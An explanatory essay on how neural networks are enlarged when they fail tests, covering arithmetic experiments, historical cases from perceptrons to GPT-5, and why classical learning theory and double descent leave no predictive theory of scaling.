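# Scaling Neural Networks Until They Work: The Practice and the Missing Predictive Theory

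## How neural networks are trained, tested and enlarged

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Such networks translate text, recognise speech and run chatbots, and the largest have hundreds of billions of parameters.

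Developers have no formula for how large a network must be to do a given job, so they commonly train one, test it, and train a larger one if it fails. This has often worked, but no existing theory lets them predict what the larger network will be able to do. Three-digit addition is a simple task that illustrates both the practice and this uncertainty.

### Training a small network to add

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) trained small language models on sums such as 128+367=495. A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or, in this experiment, a single character. The smallest model was a transformer, the design behind most current language models, in which the calculation at each position can draw on every earlier position. It had six layers and represented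 each character by 384 numbers, for a total of about 10.6 million parameters.

Training starts from random parameters and tries to reduce the loss, a measure of how improbable the network found the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for all the parameters together and p_θ for the probability that the network gave to the actual token x_t. Even guessing among the 13 characters of the addition data gives a loss of log 13, or about 2.56. At each step the training software works out the gradient, which records for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

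θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old).

The step size η, called the learning rate, is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses and training does not alter. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained a transformer of almost the same size using a more elaborate version of this rule, with a learning rate of 0.001 and 512 examples per step. The compute of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and to the number of tokens processed.

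A network can lower its loss by memorizing its training examples, so a fair test needs examples that were not in the training data. Lee and colleagues trained a network to add using 10,000 of the million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. On a held-out test set of other pairs, it got 87.18% of the sums right. Developers who compare many versions of a network also need separate examples for choosing a version and for testing it, because a score used to pick the best version tends to overstate its accuracy. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) used one set of 10,000 sums to choose among saved versions and another 10,000 to test the chosen one.

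Most language models train on general text, so addition is a downstream task, one that developers test but the training objective does not specifically target. Lee and colleagues imitated this setting by mixing about 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare with 120,000 tokens of plain sums and 814,000 tokens of sums with their working. The loss is averaged over all of this text, so it can fall because the model predicts Shakespeare better, even while its sums stay wrong. Loss and accuracy differ even on pure addition data, because part of the loss comes from the digits of the question, which are random and therefore unpredictable.

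### What a developer can change

When a network fails a test, researchers look for the cause. Lee and colleagues noticed that numbers drawn evenly from the whole range are nearly always three digits long, and that a network trained on such a sample did poorly even on two-digit sums. They rebalanced the data by length and by number of carries. The network that stuck at 87% had already been trained on the rebalanced data.

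The remaining problem was the order of the digits. The network has to produce the first digit of the answer first, but that digit can depend on the last digit of the question. For example, 499+500 is 999, but 499+501 is 1000. Lee and colleagues reversed the answers in the training data, writing 594 for 495, so that each new digit depends only on two digits of the question and a carry. Accuracy rose to 99.97% with the same network size and number of examples.

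Enlarging the network also helped. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width (the 384 numbers per character), so doubling both multiplies it by about eight. Lee and colleagues doubled both, going from 10.6 million to 85 million parameters, and the larger network was better at addition when they trained both sizes on the Shakespeare mixture.

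Developers can also collect more data, train for longer or change the method, including how they phrase the prompt. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, got 34.2% of three-digit additions right without examples, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), and about 80% when the prompt began with some solved sums. Letting a model write out intermediate reasoning has a similar effect. In tests reported in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 scored 76.6% on addition at its minimal reasoning setting and 98.4% at its maximal one.

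### Why success does not identify its cause

Developers often change several of these things between one model and the next. An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how badly this can obscure the cause of a gain. They gave each of three versions of GPT-3 some extra training on 1,000 sums, in different formats.

| Version of GPT-3 | Before extra training | Normal answers | Reversed answers | Full working |
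|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 99.8% |
| Curie | 0.0% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 99.7% |
| Davinci (largest) | 2% | 34% | 80.9% | 99.5% |

The effect of model size depends on the format of the training data. Moving from Ada to Davinci adds about 34 percentage points of accuracy if the answers are in normal order, about 75 if they are reversed, and nothing if the training data include the full working. A team that tried only Ada with normal answers and then Davinci with reversed ones would have seen accuracy rise from 0.3% to 80.9%, and might well have attributed the gain to size. Changing the format also changes the amount of compute, because the full working takes 281 tokens per sum, compared with 13 without it.

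Some confounding is harder to spot. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* concluded that a model with a fixed size of 220 million parameters can learn addition in any number format given enough training data. The experimenters made 200 passes over the set of 1,000 examples but, to save compute, only one over the set of 10 million. The model trained on the larger set still processed fifty times as many examples in total, so it had longer training as well as more varied data. Holding a setting constant can also mislead. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that under the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. A larger network that keeps the old learning rate may do badly for that reason alone.

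Isolating the cause of an improvement requires controls. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) describes a transformer with extra parameters, called a "logical mask", whose starting values encode the structure of a task such as three-digit addition. To test whether the extra parameters alone explained the improvement, the experimenters added the same number of parameters with random or zero starting values. Neither control helped consistently, which suggests that the encoded structure was responsible.

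*Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of an AI agent that proposes and tests research ideas, describes a search for better language models with at most 20 million parameters. The scoring program retrained every candidate on the same number of tokens. Changes to the training recipe and model design lowered the loss from 1.3376 to 1.2716 bits per byte, closing about a quarter of the gap to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The remaining gap does not isolate the effect of size, because GPT-2 was also trained on different text.

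A low score doesn't show whether a network was too small or training failed to find the right parameters. The network that scored 87% was almost certainly large enough. Papailiopoulos, a co-author of the addition study, runs a public contest, AdderBoard, for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. By April 2026, a trained entry with 62 parameters had scored 100% on the held-out sums. An entry with parameters worked out by hand needed 10, and the agent in *Infinity Machine* later designed one with 5. These designs are tailored to addition, and the rules leave some fixed numbers out of the count, so they are a poor guide to what a general language model needs. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a network of the original size on 40,000 plain sums mixed with Shakespeare. When prompted with solved examples, it added almost perfectly with its answers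 in normal order. Training on 10,000 plain sums had therefore failed to find parameters that add, even though the network was large enough.

### Three different questions

The claim that a larger model will be better can mean that its loss will be lower, that it will do some task the smaller one could not, or that people will be able to rely on it. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The most regular effect of scaling is on the loss. Simon and colleagues report that within one family of designs the final loss follows a smooth curve as model size, data and compute grow.

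Performance on individual tasks improves much less smoothly. With reversed answers, the small network went from being unable to add to adding perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 training sums. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a marked jump in arithmetic performance between the versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The larger version reached 80.2% on three-digit addition. Researchers call such abilities emergent when they could not be predicted from the results of smaller models, and they disagree about how many cases are genuine.

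A high test score establishes a system's reliability in use only for questions like those in the test. Lee and colleagues trained a network on reversed sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers, and it could not add two-digit numbers. Another network, trained on numbers of up to seven digits, failed on eight-digit numbers.

Far larger models have gaps of the same kind. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding pairs of numbers, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits and instructions to give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that could not run code. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits. A test at a few round lengths could easily miss this pattern. Errors in borderline carries looked largely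 independent. If each such carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, a sum with twenty such carries would be correct 82% of the time, although the same flaw would hardly show in three-digit sums. Bie and colleagues suspect that scale alone will not fix these errors, but their comparison cannot establish this, since the models differ in training and design as well as size, and newer ones have appeared since.

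### Regularity, explanation and predictive theory

A law from astronomy is a useful comparison. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found in records of planetary positions that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. If T is the period in years and a is the distance as a multiple of the Earth's, then T² = a³. Mars has a mean distance of 1.524, so the formula gives a period of 1.88 years, which matches observation. Kepler fitted the law to the planets that astronomers had measured, and it does not explain why the relationship holds or where it might fail.

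Isaac Newton's mechanics supplied the reason, a gravitational force that weakens with the square of the distance. For a planet much lighter than its star, the mechanics give

T² = 4π²a³ / GM,

where G is a constant of nature and M the mass of the star. The equation explains Kepler's law and shows that the Sun's mass was hidden in his constant. It is also a predictive theory, because it applies to orbits that nobody has observed and comes with its conditions attached. Around a star of twice the Sun's mass, a planet at the same distance needs only 71% of the time. Where planets pull noticeably on one another the simple formula fails, and Newton's laws allow astronomers to calculate by how much.

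Researchers have found regularities in neural networks, such as the smooth loss curves, and some explanations, but a sound explanation can still predict little. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* analyzes a trained one-layer network and finds that it handles the digits in separate streams, with different procedures for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. This explains how that network adds, but it can't be used to calculate whether another network will be able to add.

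Lee and colleagues came closer to a prediction. Addition can be written as a table in which each entry is the sum of its row and column numbers, and mathematicians know roughly how many entries are needed to fill in the rest. For two-digit addition, a standard algorithm for completing tables began to succeed at around 1,500 examples, and so did the network. Lee and colleagues then removed half of all three-digit numbers from the training data. The network still added those numbers almost perfectly, although table completion cannot fill in a row that has no entries. The network is therefore not just completing a table, and the agreement at 1,500 examples explains less than it first seemed to.

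Simon and colleagues note that many physical laws, including Kepler's, were known as regularities before anyone could explain them, and they expect the same of deep learning. Deep learning researchers have one advantage over Newton, who had to infer a force that nobody could see, because in a neural network "nothing about the learning process is hidden." Software can record every parameter, gradient and intermediate result, and a patient person could follow the arithmetic that leads the 10.6-million-parameter network to a wrong digit.

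They attribute the difficulty to complexity. Millions of parameters change together, in ways that depend on one another, on the data and on the hyperparameters. Theory has had partial successes, including rules for carrying a learning rate over from a narrow network to a wide one. But no framework robustly predicts even the steepness of the loss curve across realistic settings before someone has measured it. Anyone can carry out a larger network's operations exactly, but that amounts to training it. Nobody has found a shorter calculation that predicts from those operations the size at which a network that fails at a task will begin to succeed.

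## Case histories: failures that were answered with a larger network

Developers who answer a failed test with a larger network are relying on precedent, and in the 1960s the precedents pointed the other way.

### Perceptrons and the argument against scaling up

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, was an early neural network that could learn. It ran many small tests on an image, multiplied each result by a weight, and answered yes if the total passed a threshold. Training changed only the weights, not the tests, which were largely random in Rosenblatt's machines. Perhaps a hundred groups took up the idea. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) reported that the machines usually did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems became harder, and that a bigger machine or a longer run seldom helped much.

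Minsky and Papert looked for the reason in mathematics. They proved, for example, that a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece, if each of its tests sees only a small patch of the image. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that a change at either end would join them. Either change alone must raise the total above the threshold. Both changes together leave the figure in two pieces again, but no test sees both ends, so the two increases add up and the perceptron wrongly answers that the figure is connected. The proof holds for any number of tests and any choice of weights, so adding more patches of the same size cannot help.

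For other tasks, the limit is the size of the weights. To decide whether an image has an odd number of black points, a perceptron needs at least one test that examines every point. Liu's commentary on the book's mathematics gives the proof that the weights must also grow. If the total has to clear the threshold by a fixed margin, the minimum size of the largest weight doubles with each added point, from 8 for an image of four points to 524,288 for one of twenty. A demonstration on four points is therefore little guide to whether a practical machine is possible. Minsky and Papert expected no good to come from experiments that ignored such limits, which appear only when a small model grows to a useful size.

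Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue because, according to Liu, they felt that readers had missed its lesson and that history was repeating itself. By then researchers were training networks with intermediate layers. The theorem about connectedness does not apply to these networks, because training can construct the tests as well as weigh them. The worry that small demonstrations might not scale still applied. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had trained a network to recognize symmetrical rows of six points, using weights in the ratio 1:2:4 on each side of the middle. In the same solution for a row of forty points, the largest weight would have to be about half a million times the smallest.

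The theorems still hold. For one narrow class of machine, they predict the conditions under which a certain kind of enlargement will fail, which no theory does for current networks. The broader pessimism of the period has held up less well. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2022) recalls his generation's teachers warning, in the tradition of Minsky and Papert, that training by small improving steps could not work on large, irregular problems. The field took decades to find out that it can, and Church says researchers are still working out why.

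### AlexNet

The best-known reversal came in image recognition. LeNet-5, a 1998 network that read handwritten characters, had about 60,000 parameters. AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), had 60 million. They entered it in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per photograph. Their entry won, missing the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features.

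Size was one change among many. The contest supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, far more than earlier networks had. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on two graphics processors for five to six days. They used a simpler non-linear function than usual, which in one trial let a network reach a given training error six times as fast. They also switched off units at random during training and added shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, because otherwise the network memorized too much. They reached the 15.3% error rate by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of them trained with extra images, while a single network had an error rate of 18.2%.

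"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" reports that removing any of the network's middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about two percentage points, although each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the parameters. Depth evidently mattered more than a parameter count would suggest.

Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further gains simply from faster processors and bigger datasets. The winning error did fall, to 6.7% by 2014, but the contest's training set had not grown. That year's winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had 22 layers compared with AlexNet's eight, and about a twelfth as many parameters. Faster hardware made such networks easier to train, but much of the improvement came from better design.

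### When more layers made training worse

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) added layers to "plain" networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next. On a set of small images, a network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20 on both the training examples and the test examples. Memorization can't explain this, because a network that memorizes has a low training error. Training for three times as long did not fix the problem.

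The result is strange because the deeper network can compute everything the shallower one can. A deep network that contains the shallow network's trained layers, and whose remaining layers pass their input through unchanged, produces the same outputs as the shallow network. The deep network therefore has parameters at least as good as the shallow network's, but training did not find them.

He and colleagues changed the architecture so that doing nothing became easy. They added shortcuts that carry the input x of a small group of layers around the group and add it to the output:

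y = F(x) + x.

The layers now have to learn only F, the difference between the desired output and their input. If a group of layers would do best to pass its input through unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero. In the paper's main comparison the shortcuts added no parameters, so the networks were the same size with and without them. The error rates below allow one guess per ImageNet photograph.

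| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With shortcuts | 27.88% | 25.03% |

Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error slightly in the plain network and lowered it by almost three points in the network with shortcuts. At 18 layers the shortcuts made almost no difference, so a team that tested them only on small networks might have dropped the idea. Kaiming He and colleagues went on to 152 layers and won the 2015 contest, again by combining several networks, with an error of 3.57% when allowed five guesses per image.

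Kaiming He and colleagues also found that adding layers eventually stopped helping. On the small images, a network with shortcuts and 110 layers had a test error of 6.43%. One with 1,202 layers fitted its training examples almost perfectly but had a test error of 7.93%. They attributed this to memorization, since the network was very large for the amount of data. The deeper network had the higher test error in both this experiment and the earlier one, so only the training error distinguished a failure to fit the examples from fitting them too closely.

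### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, only to predict text, then tested whether it had learned other tasks along the way (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). The results were mostly poor. Its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random. It correctly answered 4.1% of a set of real questions from Google users. Its English-to-French translations scored 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. But performance was still rising with model size, and even the largest model could have fitted its training text better.

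OpenAI responded to GPT-2's poor results in question answering and translation with GPT-3, which had a broadly similar design and more than a hundred times as many parameters. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 29.9% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark correctly and scored 32.6 BLEU on English-to-French translation.

The translation score is weak evidence for the effect of size because the training data also changed. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French, because Radford and colleagues had filtered out non-English pages. About 7% of GPT-3's text was in languages other than English. A model of GPT-2's size would surely have translated better if it had been trained on much more French.

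*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* allows a better comparison on the questions, because it covers eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. The model nearest to GPT-2 in size, with 1.3 billion parameters, got about 10% of the questions right, so roughly a fifth of the improvement from 4.1% to 29.9% appeared without any increase in size. That part could have come from longer training, more examples in the prompt, or the new data, which included Wikipedia. The answers to these questions are found in Wikipedia, and GPT-2's training text had left it out. The remaining twenty points came with size and with the extra compute that a larger model uses on the same number of tokens.

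GPT-3 still failed at some tasks. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt did not help. Its developers suspected its design was the cause, since a model that reads only from left to right may struggle with tasks that involve looking back and forth between two passages.

### The Bitter Lesson

Before GPT-3 appeared, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had turned histories like these into a general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He sees a pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a more general method that can use far more computation eventually overtakes it. He also argues that because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, much more of it becomes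 available over any period longer than a typical research project. He concludes that researchers should work on methods that keep improving as computation grows, naming two, search and learning.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton gives four cases in which methods that relied on computation beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

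The chess history has little to do with networks, since learning played only a small part in the 1997 program. Sutton's argument is therefore for spending computation on general methods, and a larger network is only one way to do that.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Networks of AlexNet's kind recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture because people designed them to, and learning this from examples would require far more training. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and they add knowledge to the training set when they label it. A network can fail badly when nobody has built in something that matters. Brooks's example is a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because stop signs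 are red. He also objected that chips were no longer improving at the old rate and that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs.

The shortcuts of He and colleagues are good evidence for Brooks, since extra layers made results worse until somebody thought of the shortcuts. But the shortcuts contain no knowledge of images, and they also work for text in GPT-3, as Sutton would expect of a lasting idea. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks keep convolution and a few other built-in assumptions, and somebody has to invent the general methods he recommends. He and Brooks differ mainly on whether inventing such methods counts as building in human knowledge. I think Brooks has the stronger case on what progress has required, and Sutton on which inventions have lasted.

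Brooks correctly predicted who would pay but underestimated their willingness to do so. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

### From larger training runs to other uses of compute

Until 2024 most of that compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Epoch AI estimates that most models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. Around September 2024 developers found a way to improve models much more through post-training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and software checks the results. Training then makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely.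 Models trained this way write out long reasoning before they answer, so they also use more compute on each question.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was the last big step in the older approach of scaling up pretraining, with about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from the benchmark scores of eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of one another, and found that GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. OpenAI may still have been disappointed. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* he believes the company found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If he is right, GPT-4.5 fell short on a task OpenAI cared about even though its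 benchmark scores roughly matched the trend.

Each whole-numbered GPT before GPT-5 had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Epoch estimates that newer post-training techniques gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain would now cost $20 million, with post-training at $2 million in both cases. The factor of ten is rough, because it rests on limited data and varies from one benchmark to another.

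OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because it lacked time. Post-training a large model takes many experiments and a lot of carefully made data, and competitors were already ahead in programming. So GPT-5 leaves open whether a larger network would have been better. OpenAI also didn't use less compute overall. The comparison between the two models covers only the final training runs, and OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

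Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It cites one estimate that compute for reasoning-related post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, after which further growth would be expensive. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but checking the prediction requires estimating the compute in its final training run and deciding what to count. For example, if a larger model writes some of the training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the compute used to train the larger model belongs in the total.

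### What a record of successes can show

One success is enough to refute a claim that something cannot work, and AlexNet was good evidence against the belief that large networks were impossible to train. It is much harder to learn from such cases how often enlargement works, because failures are less likely to become famous or even public. Suppose enlarging a network solves the problem in 30 cases out of 100, and developers publish every success but only one failure in twenty. Readers will then see 30 successes and three or four failures, a success rate of about 90%. If the true rate were 90%, they would see about 99%, so the published record would look excellent in both cases.

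In all four of Sutton's histories, methods that relied on more computation eventually did better, and he does not discuss fields where this has yet to happen. The failure of the plain networks of He and colleagues is unusually well documented, but it was published together with the fix. Companies could have many unpublished failures. Media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Outsiders don't know in how many of those experiments a larger model performed no better.

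Even the released models are hard to compare, because building a much larger one requires other changes. GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any one of OpenAI's clusters could supply, so the company had to train it across several. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, says in an interview excerpted in *GPT 4.5* that the company could not have trained the model on the same software and hardware setup as GPT-4.

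The practice also has no natural stopping point, because one can always say that a failed network was still too small, and sometimes this is true. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored at chance on the word-meaning test, and its developers suspected the left-to-right design. Two years later Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, beat chance with 540 billion parameters, as *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes. The plain image networks, however, needed a change of design rather than more layers. In 2020 nobody could have told from GPT-3's score alone whether it needed more parameters or a different design.

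## Classical learning theory and the unexpected success of very large networks

AlexNet had fifty parameters for every photograph in its training set. Textbook statistics, drawing on statistical learning theory, gave good reason to expect such a network to memorize its examples and fail on new ones. The theory gives conditions under which a model's error on its training examples is a good guide to its error on new ones. Its theorems are correct, but they guarantee almost nothing about networks of this size, and researchers still disagree about why such networks succeed.

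### The classical guarantee

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every image. Suppose someone chooses one before seeing any data and then tests it on n randomly drawn examples. Its error rate on those examples will probably be close to its true error rate, for the same reason that a large opinion poll is usually about right. By a standard inequality, the probability that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

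Training breaks this argument, because it uses the examples to pick the classifier, and one of many candidates may fit them by luck. The classical remedy is to consider all N classifiers that training could return. The probability that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

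A network with p parameters of b bits each can represent at most N = 2^(bp) classifiers, so ln N grows in proportion to p. When the number of classifiers is infinite, a measure of capacity replaces ln N. For two-way classification the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that a guarantee covering every possible source of data exists only if the capacity is finite. Capacity usually rises with the number of parameters, but the curves sin(αx) have infinite capacity with only one parameter.

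Without its constants and logarithms, the term added to the training error is about √(capacity/n), where n is the number of training examples. For a network with a capacity of 1,000,000 and 50,000 training examples, that is √20, or about 4.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound excludes nothing, and researchers call it vacuous. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 100 million examples.

A network may do much better than a vacuous bound guarantees, because the bound covers the worst case. But statisticians expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve, falling as models became large enough to capture the pattern in the data and rising as they began to fit noise. A standard textbook warned that a model with no training error would typically do badly on new data.

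### Networks that memorize random labels

Perhaps a network's capacity overstates what it can learn through training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. They trained several networks on the real labels and again on random ones, with the same hyperparameters. The table shows results for two of these networks, trained without any of the usual measures against memorization.

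| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, real or random labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels in 1,000 categories.

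The classical term depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples, so it is the same for real and random labels. With random labels, Inception's test error was 90 percentage points above its training error, so a valid term must be at least about 0.9, even though the difference with real labels was only 14 points. Restricting the class to functions that training can reach does not lower this minimum, because training reached functions that memorize the random labels.

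Size does not explain the results either. The two networks have almost the same number of parameters and both fit their training data perfectly, yet their test accuracies on real labels differ by 33 percentage points. The better one has convolutional layers, which build in the kind of assumption about images that Brooks stressed in his reply to Sutton.

Zhang and colleagues also examined regularizers, additions to training meant to discourage memorization. Adding shifted copies of the images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, removing all the regularizers lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, but it was still 59.8%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. They concluded that regularizers help but are unlikely to be the fundamental reason that networks generalize.

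Noisy data create a further difficulty for any bound on the difference between training and test error. Suppose even the best possible classifier would get 10% of new labels wrong. A network that fits every training label then has zero training error and at least 10% test error, however many examples it has seen. The difference never shrinks to zero, even though the network may perform almost as well as the best possible classifier.

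### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that the U-shaped curve is only the first part of a longer one. They fitted models of increasing size to 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each model computed random features of the image and learned only how to weight them, much like Rosenblatt's perceptron. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit its training data and its predictions were worthless. With more features the error fell again, below the lowest point of the U. This pattern is called double descent.

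An ordinary two-layer network behaved similarly. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs, the peak came at only about 50 hidden units, which is about 40,000 parameters, or one for each output on each example.

The usual explanation is that a model at the peak has essentially one way to fit the examples, and fitting the noisy ones distorts its other predictions. A larger model has many ways to fit them all, some of which distort those predictions less.

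Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern networks. They trained residual networks, the type with shortcuts introduced by Kaiming He and colleagues, at increasing widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the images given wrong labels. Test error peaked near the width at which the network could just fit its training set. With correct labels, test error on CIFAR-10 plateaued instead, but on a harder dataset with 100 categories it still peaked. Training a large network for longer could also make its test error rise and then fall.

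More data could hurt too. Transformers trained on 18,000 sentence pairs generally translated better than those trained on 4,000. But fitting more examples takes a larger model, so the peak in test error moved to larger sizes, and some models near the new peak did worse with 18,000 pairs than with 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that the effect does not require a neural network.

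Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. They conjecture that raising this complexity helps when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may hurt when the two are close. They acknowledge that the conjecture is informal. They chose their cut-off for "almost no error" by rule of thumb and could not say how wide the range is where raising complexity may hurt. A developer has to train networks to find out where that range lies.

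Counting parameters is a poor way to judge what a network can fit. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet might take a billion parameters, using the rule of one parameter per output per example. Yet a network with only about 25 million parameters learned 95% of randomly assigned ImageNet labels.

Double descent seems to have limited practical importance for today's largest models. Stopping training at the best moment usually removes the peak, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that scaling studies of language models generally don't show one. Even past the peak, enlarging a network can make it perform worse. The 1,202-layer image network of He and colleagues did worse than a much shallower one, though they added depth, while Nakkiran and colleagues varied width.

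Part of the dispute over double descent is about how to measure a network's complexity, which is plotted on the horizontal axis. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on test images and finds that, past the peak in test error, this number falls as the network grows. Other researchers have argued that double descent disappears once complexity is measured properly. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) objects that their measure depends on test error, which rules out double descent by construction. Using a different measure, it still finds a second descent in some cases, though it judges that one of these, on MNIST, may be an artefact of a change in how the networks were initialized.

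### Implicit bias

If many settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly, something must determine which one training finds. A tiny linear problem shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which requires

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

The solutions include (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), which all fit the example but predict 5, 3 and 1 for a new input (1, 0). With a squared error, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights along that direction. If it starts from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2). This is the solution with the smallest norm, meaning that its squared weights have the lowest sum, 1 + 4 = 5. The preference for small weights comes from the starting point and the update rule, not from the error being minimized, and researchers call it an implicit bias.

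The same argument works for any linear problem Xw = y with more weights than examples. Each row of X is an example, and every gradient is a combination of the rows. If the rows are independent, gradient descent from zero arrives at

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

which is again the solution of smallest norm.

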